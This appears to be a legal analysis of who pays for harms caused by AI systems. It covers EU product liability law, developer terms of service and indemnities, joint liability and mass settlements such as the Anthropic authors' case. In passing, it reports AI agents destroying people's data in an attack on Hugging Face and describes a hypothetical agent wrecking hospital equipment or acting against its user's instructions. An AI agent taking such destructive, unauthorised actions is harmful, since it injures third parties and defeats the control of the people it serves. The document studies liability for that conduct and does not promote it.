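The answer may also depend on the country, because the directive lets member states exclude this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it for all products. Germany is keeping the defence, except for products of genetic engineering.

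Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable for a product it neither placed on the EU market nor put into service. If OpenAI tested its unreleased model outside the EU, the directive would not cover its agents' attack on Hugging Face, even for individuals whose data the agents destroyed. Using an unreleased model for the first time within the EU could count as putting it into service if done in the course of business.

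The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its maker develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so a student who publishes a model as a hobby is not liable under it. A company that gives away its weights to attract paying customers may still be liable, because the directive can cover products supplied free of charge. If a business builds a hobbyist's model into a commercial product, the business is liable for the model's defects.

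A developer cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit this liability, which matters most to its own customers. Victims generally have three years to sue from when they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years after for injuries that are slow to appear.

### The cyberattack under European law

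If the whole attack had taken place in the EU, the directive would cover a tenth of the losses:

| Loss | Amount | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical bills, lost earnings and similar losses | $1 billion | Yes, if victims establish a defect and causation |
| Pain and grief | $1 billion | As far as national law allows |
| Physical damage to business equipment | $3 billion | No |
| Lost business with no physical damage | $15 billion | No |

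Businesses would have to use national law, which usually means proving fault. Germany's civil code protects property against careless damage, so a hospital could claim for its ruined machines, but a shop generally could not claim for lost sales. France's civil code requires a person at fault to repair the damage caused, with no general exclusion for pure economic loss. A French shop could recover its lost sales in principle, but it would have to convince a judge that they were a direct enough result of the developer's fault.

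### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, tried to make these fault-based claims easier. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped businesses as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. They could also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's behaviour if the claimant showed that:

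- the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the system did
- what the system did had caused the damage

For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove. A hospital could have used the presumption to link the developer's poor monitoring to the agent's destruction of the hospital's machines. It would not have helped the German shop, because the proposal let each country decide which losses were recoverable.

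In February 2025, soon after US Vice-President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation in Paris, the Commission announced that it planned to drop its proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have played a part but finds that the proposal was already in trouble. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

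IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have produced different rules in different countries. The directive did set only minimum standards, which states could exceed, but withdrawing it leaves 27 sets of fault rules with no common minimum for AI. A committee of the European Parliament had considered the proposal premature and unnecessary. Not every government opposed it, though, and the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that Poland wanted to continue work on it while chairing the Council of member states in early 2025.

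The attacks by AI agents in 2026 reopened the argument. In a parliamentary debate that October, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake", while the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability law covering the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari's answer is weak on compensation, because the AI Act lets regulators fine developers but gives victims no right to damages. Van Sparrentak's proposal would address the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The Commission defended the withdrawal after lawmakers called for the directive's revival (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

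### Collective actions

Many victims will have claims too small to justify hiring a lawyer, even when the total damage is large. If a faulty agent wipes €300 of personal files from each of a million people, the total is €300 million. The 1985 directive excluded the first €500 of property damage. The new directive has no such threshold, so claims like these are worth bringing if somebody can combine them.

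The new directive leaves the procedure for group claims to other laws, chiefly the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions, which lets approved bodies such as consumer associations sue a company for compensation on behalf of many consumers. Each country decides whether its residents must sign up (opt in) or are included unless they object (opt out), but consumers from other countries must opt in. Dutch law generally includes Dutch residents automatically, while German consumers have to register, so a developer could face a much larger group of claimants in the Netherlands than in Germany over the same defect.

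European collective actions are usually less threatening to a company than American class actions. The losing side normally pays the winner's legal costs, which discourages speculative suits, and punitive damages are rare. Representative actions under the 2020 directive are only for consumers, so a nurse injured at work might have a good product liability claim but no right to join one. But the Netherlands lets businesses join collective actions, and Germany treats very small firms as consumers for this purpose. A shop can sue more cheaply by joining a collective action, but it can recover lost sales only if national law allows compensation for them.

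## How contracts and courts divide the bill among developers, deployers and users

A developer's first protection against claims by its customers is the contract they accepted, which can limit what the developer owes them and even make them pay its legal bills. The contract rarely affects claims by people who never agreed to it. When those people win in court, tort law determines how much each liable party has to pay.

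### Terms for individual users

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) both offer the service "as is", with no warranty, or legal promise, about its quality. Both also cap what the company owes a user, as do Google's general terms.

| Developer | Version in effect from | Most it agrees to owe a user | Who must indemnify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 January 2026 | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Business users |
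| Anthropic | 8 October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | All users |
| Google | 22 May 2024 | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | Business users |

A user who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover up to $240 from OpenAI but only $120 from Anthropic. A user on a free plan could recover up to $100 from either company, even if a faulty agent had emptied their bank account.

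Anthropic's unusually broad indemnity makes individuals cover the company's losses and legal fees in any claim related to their use of the service. In the same terms, Anthropic makes users responsible for everything an agent does for them, while warning that its actions may not "operate as you intended". Read literally, the terms would require a user whose agent wiped a stranger's files against instructions to pay whatever the stranger won from Anthropic. A judge might well refuse to enforce that against an individual. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, raised a similar doubt in September 2026. He rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on developers or the users who instruct them, but he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result nobody foresaw, according to Free Press Journal's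 *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

OpenAI also requires users to settle disputes by arbitration, a private hearing before a paid decision-maker instead of a judge and jury. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Those who do not cannot join a class action, though they can still bring small claims in court. If at least 25 people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company groups them into batches of up to 50. If 100,000 users brought such claims, they would therefore need at least 2,000 hearings. Google's general terms contain no arbitration clause, but American users must bring disputes in the courts of Santa Clara County, California.

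### When courts refuse to enforce a term

US federal law strongly favours arbitration. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced a ban on class actions in a phone contract, even though it would have been unenforceable under California law. But courts can still reject arbitration rules that are extremely one-sided. The Ninth Circuit did so in *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a case brought by ticket buyers, partly because a few test cases could decide everyone else's claims. OpenAI's arbitration batches are fairer, since each claimant takes part in a hearing.

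Liability caps are easier to attack, at least when somebody is hurt. California law governs OpenAI's terms, and it does not let a company contract out of responsibility for fraud or deliberate injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to clauses that only limit damages. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old girl had drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a release. The court held that the release could not cover gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care. A $100 cap on damages for a death is almost the same as a release, so a developer that ignored repeated warnings about an agent would probably lose the cap's protection.

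Since the 1960s, California's courts have refused to let manufacturers disclaim strict liability to consumers for injuries from defective products, so if ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI's liability cap is nearly useless against an injured user. British law goes further and forbids businesses to limit their liability to consumers for death or injury they cause by negligence.

Many chatbot claimants can also argue that the contract does not bind them. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and Adam Raine was 16. Relatives who sue for wrongful death bring their own claim, and California's courts have generally held that the dead person's arbitration agreement does not bind them, except in medical malpractice cases.

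Judges are less sympathetic to businesses because they assume a business can read a contract and negotiate. Even so, Anthropic warned in a draft of its stock market prospectus that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Free Press Journal reports that the company also told investors its contractual caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for such claims.

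### Terms for business customers

A start-up that builds on a developer's model signs different terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither side can claim lost profits or lost data. The version tracked in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* took effect on 17 June 2025. If the start-up had paid $2 million in fees and a faulty model then destroyed its business, it could recover at most $2 million, whether it sued for breach of contract, negligence or a defective product, and it would have to take the claim to an arbitrator. OpenAI's business terms also combine arbitration with a 12-month cap, according to an automated summary, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

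The cap in Anthropic's commercial terms does not apply to the indemnities that Anthropic and its customers give each other. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that their use of its models, or the output, infringes somebody's intellectual property, and to pay any resulting judgment. Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification* quotes the company's announcement that this protection would begin for API customers on 1 January 2024. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had announced similar protection in late 2023.

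The indemnity brings liability back to the developer. If authors sued 500 companies over text that Claude had written for them, Anthropic might have to defend all 500 and pay every judgment, with no overall limit. This is sensible, because a customer cannot inspect the training data and would hesitate to buy a model that might expose it to statutory damages of up to $150,000 per book. But Anthropic does not pay to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's own data, from changes the customer made to the output or from combining the model with other technology. A start-up that builds an agent does the last of these, so the two companies could easily disagree about which one caused the infringement.

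The standard indemnity does not cover claims for deaths, injuries or hacked computers, and the customer may have to indemnify the developer against them. Anthropic, for example, requires customers to cover claims against it related to use that breaks its usage policy, including use by the customer's own users. If the developer in the running example had the same terms, the small start-up would have to cover the hospitals' lawsuits against the developer, because the criminal was the start-up's user, and on paper it could owe the developer billions of dollars.

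The developer would have trouble enforcing that indemnity. It does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from the developer's own wilful misconduct or violation of law, and California's courts are reluctant to read an indemnity as covering the active negligence of the party it protects unless the contract clearly provides for it. Anthropic's promise to indemnify a start-up is valuable because Anthropic has money to back it, but the same promise from the start-up would be close to worthless in a catastrophe because the start-up could not pay.

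Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, discloses this exposure to investors. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the prospectus mentions "uncapped indemnities", which is consistent with the exception in the commercial terms. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts and may have obtained wider protection than the standard terms give. The company also expects claims for negligence, defective products and failure to warn over customers' use of its models, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Companies list remote risks in these filings as well as likely ones, because investors can sue over risks left out. The filing is therefore good evidence that the uncapped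 promises exist but weak evidence that Anthropic will have to pay much under them.

### Victims who never agreed to the terms

A patient whose hospital lost its computers did not sign any of these contracts, so the caps do not reduce her tort claim against the developer or the start-up.

Some victims will also be customers of the developer. OpenAI's arbitration clause covers any claim "arising out of or relating to" its terms or services, so the company could try to apply it to a shopkeeper who uses ChatGPT for recipes and loses business in an attack unrelated to that use. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, after a woman died of an allergic reaction following a meal at a restaurant in a Disney shopping complex. The company said her widower had to arbitrate because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service, but it dropped the argument after a public outcry, before a judge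 ruled on it. A court would probably find the shopkeeper's claim too remote from his use of ChatGPT, but the developer could delay him for months by raising the point.

### Joint and several liability

When several parties cause one injury, a court has to decide how much the victim can collect from each. Joint and several liability lets her collect all her damages from any one of them, while several liability limits her to each party's share. A party that pays more than its share can demand the difference from the others, which is called contribution.

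California uses both rules. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and property damage, but each owes only its own share of noneconomic losses, such as pain and grief. Voters created this split in 1986 by approving Proposition 51, after cities and insurers complained that defendants with a small part of the blame were paying entire judgments because they were the only ones with money.

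Victims of the cyberattack can probably recover at most $5 billion of their $20 billion in losses. Suppose that a jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the criminal, 25 percent to the developer and 15 percent to the start-up, and that only the developer can pay. It owes

$4 billion + (25% × $1 billion) = $4.25 billion

The $4 billion consists of $1 billion in financial losses from deaths and injuries and $3 billion in damage to equipment. The victims do not receive the other $750 million, which is for pain and grief.

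Jurors can assign fault to a criminal even when he is missing or penniless. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man was attacked in the car park of a California bar, and the jury put 75 percent of the fault on the attacker, 20 percent on the bar and 5 percent on the victim. The appeals court held that the bar owed only 20 percent of the noneconomic damages.

The developer's percentage makes surprisingly little difference to what it pays. At 5 percent of the fault it would owe $4.05 billion, and at 50 percent it would owe $4.5 billion. Its lawyers therefore have much more to gain by showing that it was not at fault at all, or did not cause the harm, than by shifting blame to the start-up. Other states' rules would produce very different totals from the same verdict:

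| Rule | Developer pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several for all losses (Massachusetts) | $5 billion | Nothing |
| Joint and several for economic losses only (California) | $4.25 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Several, for most defendants with half the fault or less (Texas) | $1.25 billion | $3.75 billion |

The two sides would fight hard over which state's law applies, since $3.75 billion depends on it.

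The legal basis of the claim can also change how much the developer owes. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court held that companies in the supply chain of a single defective product could not divide noneconomic damages, such as those for pain and grief, among themselves. If the victims won because the agent was a defective product, and the court treated the model as part of that product, the developer would probably also owe the start-up's 15 percent share of those damages, which would raise its bill to $4.4 billion.

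After paying $4.25 billion, the developer could seek contribution, but it will recover almost none of what it overpaid. Its 25 percent share of the $5 billion is $1.25 billion, so it has overpaid by $3 billion, of which $2.4 billion is the criminal's share and $0.6 billion is the start-up's.

If the deployer were instead a large software company, it would share the bill with the developer. California's courts divide a penniless party's share of the joint liability among those who can pay, in proportion to their fault. The developer and the deployer would therefore split the $4 billion 25 to 15, or $2.5 billion and $1.5 billion. With their own shares of the damages for pain and grief, they would pay $2.75 billion and $1.65 billion in total. The victims would fail to recover only the criminal's $0.6 billion share of those damages.

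### Whether the developer or the deployer should pay

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) developed a common approach in the economics of law, which places a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. For many AI harms, that is the developer, because it trains the model and builds the safeguards, and one repair protects every deployer's customers at once. The developer can also notice when the same criminal tries the same trick on 20 apps, while each deployer sees only its own traffic.

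But the deployer often knows things the developer cannot. Security firms lawfully attack their clients' computers to find weaknesses, and their prompts may look to the developer much like a criminal's. The start-up can check whether a hospital has hired its customer. It also decides which systems the agent can reach and whether a person must approve each step. Anthropic's commercial terms leave customers to decide when a human should review a model's output, which is reasonable because the company may not know when that output is something as serious as a drug dosage.

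These considerations alone would favour making each company pay for its own mistakes, but a start-up cannot lose more than it has. Suppose it is worth $10 million, and a $1 million programme of identity checks would cut the chance of the attack by 0.1 percentage points. The checks would prevent 0.001 × $5 billion, or $5 million, of expected recoverable losses, which is well above their cost. But they would save the start-up at most 0.001 × $10 million, or $10,000. A start-up that considers only its own finances will not buy them, even if the law clearly says it should.

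A developer that expects to pay for its customers' failures has a reason to insist on the checks, and it has the means to do so. Anthropic, for example, can require business customers to verify their identity and how they use its models, and can suspend those that break its policies. It could also charge risky customers more or make them buy insurance.

Requiring developers to supervise their customers has drawbacks. Cautious developers might refuse to serve small companies, and those that sell their own agents could use safety as an excuse to shut out competitors. Close monitoring also means reading more of what customers write, including confidential business and medical information. These problems justify limits on what a developer must check, but they are a poor reason to leave an injured patient with a claim against a company that has no money to pay it.

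A fairer objection is that the developer in the running example carries a quarter of the fault but pays 85 percent of the damages. If it did not cover the share of those who cannot pay, however, the victims would bear that loss, and they did nothing wrong. Joint liability with a right to contribution is a good compromise because the developer guarantees payment while a solvent deployer still pays for its own failures. A developer that took reasonable care should not owe $4 billion just because it can pay, so the compromise works only if courts are strict about establishing fault first.

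### Open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights may have no contract with the person who eventually uses the model, because one business may download the weights, another retrain them and a third sell an app based on the result. Developers usually attach a licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, from July 2024, supplies the model "as is" and requires anyone who uses or distributes it to indemnify Meta against third-party claims. A criminal who copied the files from someone else will not honour that indemnity, though a large company that builds on the model may.

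The licence does not bind the criminal's victims either, so they can still sue the developer in tort. The better view is that the court should ask whether releasing the weights was reasonable given what the developer's tests had shown. Releasing a small language model that can summarise emails would easily count as reasonable, while releasing a model that had broken into test networks might not. The developer can argue that it has no control over downloaded copies and should not be liable for events it had no power to stop, but on this view it gave up that power knowingly when it published the weights.

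Deployers are more exposed when they use open weights. A start-up that downloads a free model usually has no copyright indemnity and nobody to share the cost of defending a lawsuit. It also controls more of the system, since it runs the model itself and can add or remove safeguards, so a jury would probably assign it a larger share of the fault.

Joint liability is harshest on small open-weight developers. If a jury gave a university spin-off 5 percent of the fault for releasing the model behind the cyberattack, California's rule would make it liable for $4.05 billion, though it had earned nothing from the criminal or the start-up. It would go bankrupt long before paying that, and victims would recover little. Making open-weight developers liable only for their own share would reduce the spin-off's bill to $250 million, but a trillion-dollar company that published its weights would get the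 same reduction. The developer's size matters more here than whether it charged for the model.

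## How mass claims are settled

The developer in the running example would owe $4.25 billion if it lost at trial in California. It would more likely agree to pay a smaller sum before a verdict, because a trial over a mass claim is slow, expensive and risky for both sides.

### Why both sides prefer a deal

Suppose the victims' lawyers and the developer's lawyers all put the victims' chance of winning at 40 percent. The expected judgment is

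0.4 × $4.25 billion = $1.7 billion

If a trial and appeals would cost each side $100 million, the developer saves money by settling for anything below $1.8 billion, and the victims gain by accepting anything above $1.6 billion.

Delay lowers the smallest settlement victims would accept, while a developer with $100 billion of liquid assets can afford to wait. A family with hospital bills to pay may value a dollar received in five years at only 60 cents today. If all the victims valued future money at that rate, they would accept as little as $0.92 billion (0.6 × $1.7 billion, less the $100 million in costs).

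Talks fail when the two sides disagree about the victims' chances of winning. If the victims put their chances at 60 percent and the developer puts them at 20 percent, the victims want at least $2.45 billion and the developer offers at most $0.95 billion. Settlements often come soon after an important ruling because the ruling brings the two estimates closer together.

A company may also pay more than the expected cost of a claim to avoid a verdict it could not survive. A 2 percent chance of losing $72 billion has an expected cost of $1.44 billion, but the company might settle for much more. In *In re Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1995), Judge Posner's court broke up a class of haemophiliacs who had caught HIV from blood products. The manufacturers had won 12 of the first 13 individual trials, and Posner objected to letting a single jury decide the fate of a whole industry. He thought companies facing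 such a risk would settle even weak claims.

### Class actions and coordinated suits

The result of a class action for damages binds every member of the class who does not opt out. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can certify a class only if it has too many members to sue together as individual plaintiffs, the members share questions of law or fact, and the named claimants have typical claims and will protect the class's interests. For most damages claims, the shared questions must also predominate over the individual ones, and a class action must be better than other ways of resolving the claims.

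When individual questions predominate, claimants sue separately and a single judge manages the stages their cases share. The federal courts call this multidistrict litigation, and California's coordinated proceeding against OpenAI works similarly. The judge usually picks a few cases for early trials, known as bellwethers, which give both sides an idea of what juries will do. The company may then offer a schedule of payments that vary with the injury's severity.

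In 2007, Merck settled the litigation over its painkiller Vioxx for $4.85 billion, after juries had decided fewer than 20 cases. Each claimant could refuse the offer, so Merck reserved the right to withdraw if fewer than 85 percent accepted.

### What a judge must approve

Unlike most settlements of an individual adult's injury claim, a class settlement needs a judge's approval, because most class members took no part in the negotiations and the lawyers on both sides want the deal to go through once they have made it. The judge first decides whether the proposal is good enough to send to the class. Members then have time to claim, object or opt out before a final hearing, where the judge can approve the settlement only if it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge considers how well the class was represented, whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, what members receive given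 the risks of a trial, and whether the settlement treats them equitably.

A judge can refuse a settlement but cannot rewrite it. She has more control over the lawyers' fees, which come out of the class members' money. In the Anthropic case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Judge Alsup retired, balked at the deal months before approving it and pressed the claimants' lawyers for a clearer account of their fees, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*.

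The lawyers first asked for 20 percent of the fund, or $300 million, then reduced their request to $187.5 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) awarded them $101.6 million. Judge Martínez-Olguín calculated this by multiplying the value of the lawyers' time, about $27.1 million at hourly rates of up to $2,250, by 3.75. Her decision left the class about $86 million more than the reduced request would have, or roughly $190 for each book claimed.

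### How *Bartz v. Anthropic* came to settle

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024. On 23 June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent. But he held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's downloading and storing of more than 7 million pirated books, as the Daily Journal reports. Anthropic had won on the issue most important to its business, but it still had to defend the piracy, which was the conduct a jury was least likely to excuse.

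In July Alsup certified the class, which expanded the case from a few writers' books to hundreds of thousands, and set the trial for December. The law professor Ed Lee saw "at least the potential for business-ending liability" (Fortune, 2025). *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Anthropic complained to a court of "inordinate pressure" to settle, and puts the possible damages at up to $1 trillion. That figure, roughly $150,000 for each of 7 million books, greatly exaggerates what the class could have won, because most of the files were duplicates or fell outside the class for other reasons.

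Anthropic and the authors suing it signed a term sheet on 25 August 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, and a full agreement on 5 September. Anthropic had already asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification. By settling, each side gave up the chance of a better result to avoid the risk of a much worse one. If the appeals court had agreed with Anthropic, most authors would have had to sue alone or give up. If it had refused, the company would have gone to trial within months with little hope of relief.

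### The price of a book

The class covers books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number whose owners had registered the copyright in time to claim statutory damages. The final list has 482,460 works, so the average payment before costs is

$1.5 billion / 482,460 = $3,109

The statutory amounts give a very wide range of possible verdicts for the same list:

| Basis | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
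| Lowest award for innocent infringement | $200 | $0.1 billion |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $0.36 billion |
| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is about four times the ordinary minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. Many objecting authors thought it too low. Martínez-Olguín replied that they had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial. The most common award in copyright cases is $750 a work, and a much larger jury award might not have stood, since judges have questioned whether enormous statutory awards to large classes violate due process. Her reasoning is convincing for the maximum of $72.4 billion, which no appeals court was likely to uphold, but less so for an award of, say, $10,000 a work. That would have totaled $4.8 billion, well within the ordinary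 range, and the company had knowingly used pirate libraries.

Many authors will receive less than $3,109. If a book is still under contract, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default, except for educational works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes the anger this caused and calculates that the publisher Bloomsbury will receive about $21 million for its 14,087 titles on the list. Some writers get nothing because their publishers never registered the copyright. They can still sue, but without timely registration they generally cannot claim statutory damages.

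If nobody claimed or opted out for a book, its owners receive no money and can no longer sue over the claims the settlement covers, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. This outcome is less common than in most class actions, because people filed claims for about 93 percent of the works.

Only 350 valid requests to opt out of Anthropic's settlement arrived on time, covering 1,802 works. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since sued, including the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, whom the judge allowed to opt out late because she had suffered a stroke. Maximum statutory damages for the 1,802 works would total $270 million. Anthropic has therefore settled most of its potential liability and can contest the rest in court without risking the company.

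### When Anthropic pays

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) divides the $1.5 billion into four instalments:

| Amount | Latest due date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Five business days after preliminary approval | Paid |
| $300 million | Five business days after final approval | Paid |
| $450 million plus interest | 12 months after preliminary approval, or sooner after a large financing | Paid 19 August 2026 |
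| $450 million plus interest | 25 September 2027, or sooner after a large financing | Due after the November 2026 share sale |

Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed with the court on 2 September, records the August payment. Anthropic paid five weeks before the latest possible date, probably because the agreement required it. A sale of preferred stock that raised at least $5 billion would move the deadline up to 30 days after the sale closed or after final approval, whichever was later. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists sales of $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May. Final approval came on 20 July, so the new deadline was probably 19 August.

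A stock market flotation that raises at least $10 billion also brings forward the last instalment. Anthropic's flotation raised $81.3 billion, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), so the money should fall due in December 2026, nine months early. This arrangement suited a young company that expected to raise money but did not want to pay $1.5 billion at once. However, authors would still have been waiting for $900 million if the company had run into trouble first.

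Class Counsel calculated a first payment of $2,203.56 for each of 449,731 claimed works, after fees and expenses. The last instalment should add about $930 per work, plus interest. An author who splits the money equally with a publisher would get roughly $1,570 per work in total. Two groups of lawyers have appealed over their exclusion from the fee award, but the appeals do not delay payments to the class. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that money began to reach authors in the week of 23 November, 27 months after Bartz sued.

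### The Character.AI settlements

Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character Technologies, its two founders and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, including the Garcia case. The families alleged that Character Technologies' chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides or otherwise harmed the children.

The filings did not disclose the terms, so the public does not know how much the families received, how Google and the much smaller Character.AI split the cost, whether insurers contributed, or whether the companies promised to change anything. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, but it announced that restriction before the settlement, so it may not be one of the terms. A judge usually has to approve a settlement when the claimant is a child, but judges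 often let the parties keep the sum secret.

Privacy is valuable to a bereaved family, and a company may pay more to keep a settlement confidential. But confidentiality puts families who sue later at a disadvantage. Someone with a similar claim against OpenAI cannot tell whether the earlier death cases settled for $500,000 or $50 million. Some of Garcia's lawyers also represent families suing OpenAI, so they presumably know, but a confidentiality clause would normally prevent them from revealing the figure even to a new client. The companies can use what they paid as a guide to their next offer.

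Because the terms are secret, the settlements are also nearly useless as evidence of what a developer is likely to pay for a death. Google had argued that it neither built nor ran the app, yet it joined a settlement, and may have paid into it, rather than let a jury decide. It may have feared being found liable, wanted to avoid weeks of testimony about a dead 14-year-old, or both.

### Why injuries are harder to settle as a class

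The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had nearly identical claims and did not have to prove their losses. A family that blames a chatbot for a suicide must prove what the chatbot said, what else was happening in the person's life and whether a safer design would have made a difference. Proving these things for one family would do little to settle another's case, and the law may vary by state, so a judge is unlikely to find that the shared questions predominate over the individual ones.

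The cyberattack falls in between. Every hospital would ask whether the developer should have monitored its agents, and a court might be able to use logs to answer that for all of them. But the hospitals would have different losses, and the patients would have different injuries. A judge could let the shared question be decided in a class action and leave damages for later, or the parties could agree on a formula for damages.

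After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP agreed to a settlement with businesses and property owners that used formulas comparing their income before and after the spill. Most of them therefore did not have to prove their losses in court. An appeals court upheld the settlement in 2014, although BP objected that the formula paid some businesses the spill had not harmed. BP first estimated the cost at $7.8 billion but paid considerably more, which would give an AI developer reason to seek a cap before agreeing to a formula.

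A settlement can also cover claims that would probably fail. The economic loss rule would bar most of the $15 billion in lost business from the cyberattack, but suppose there were a 5 percent chance that a court would make an exception. With a 40 percent chance of proving the developer liable, the claims would have an expected value of

0.05 × 0.4 × $15 billion = $0.3 billion

The developer might pay that to be rid of them, although each business would get only 2 cents for every dollar it had lost.

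### Victims who do not know they are victims

A company that pays billions to settle wants to end all claims, including those of people who have not yet fallen ill or discovered their losses. In two asbestos cases, the US Supreme Court made that very difficult.

*Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) concerned a settlement between 20 asbestos companies and everyone exposed to their products who had not yet sued, possibly millions of people. Some already had cancer, while others were healthy and might remain so. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion rejected the class, partly because the same representatives could not bargain for both groups. Sick people want generous payments now, while healthy people want a fund that keeps up with inflation and still has money in 30 years. The Court also doubted that any notice could be adequate for people who might not know they had been exposed, or who had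 no reason yet to consider opting out.

In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that gave claimants no right to opt out. Fibreboard, an asbestos manufacturer, and its insurers had agreed to a $1.535 billion fund and argued that there was too little money for everyone to sue separately. Courts can bind everyone to a settlement when a fixed fund really is too small to pay all the claims, as when several people have claims on one bank account. But Fibreboard and the claimants' lawyers had set the size of this fund by agreement, and the company, worth about $235 million, was to contribute only $500,000 of its own money. The Court objected that Fibreboard would keep nearly all its wealth while its victims lost their right to a trial.

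Both objections would apply to many AI harms. If the agent in the running example also copied patients' records, criminals might use them for fraud years later, and those patients would have different interests from a hospital with ruined machines. Chatbot cases are even harder to settle, because nobody can represent users whom a future conversation will harm. OpenAI could settle with every family that has sued and still be liable to the next one. A developer with $100 billion of liquid assets also could not plausibly tell a court that it had only $5 billion to pay claimants.

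Later courts have allowed some settlements that cover future illness. In 2016 an appeals court upheld the National Football League's agreement with more than 20,000 retired players over brain injuries, which covers players diagnosed over the following decades. The players already diagnosed and those who were still healthy had separate representatives, and the league promised to pay every qualifying claim instead of setting a fixed sum. The retired players were also a known group who understood what had happened to them. A developer could reach a similar settlement after an attack on identifiable hospitals, but probably not with all the users of a chatbot.

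*Bartz* avoided the problem because the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* releases only claims about listed books and Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025. It does not release claims about what the models produce. When the court approved the agreement, it mentioned the proposed Google Books settlement, which a New York judge rejected in 2011 in part because it would have released claims over future uses of authors' work.

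The narrow release protects authors but leaves Anthropic open to further suits. AllMind counts 21,231 works in a suit by Concord and other music publishers. The total would be $3.18 billion at $150,000 per work, or $66 million at the $3,109 that Anthropic agreed to pay per book. Both sides now know the book price, though neither has to accept it.

### Settlement as a way of allocating responsibility

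Victims who refuse to settle can wait many years. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, a jury awarded fishermen and others $5 billion in punitive damages. Exxon appealed for 14 years, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court reduced the award to about $500 million. Thousands of claimants had died by then. The *Bartz* authors may have given up a larger award by settling, but most of their money came within 15 months of the agreement.

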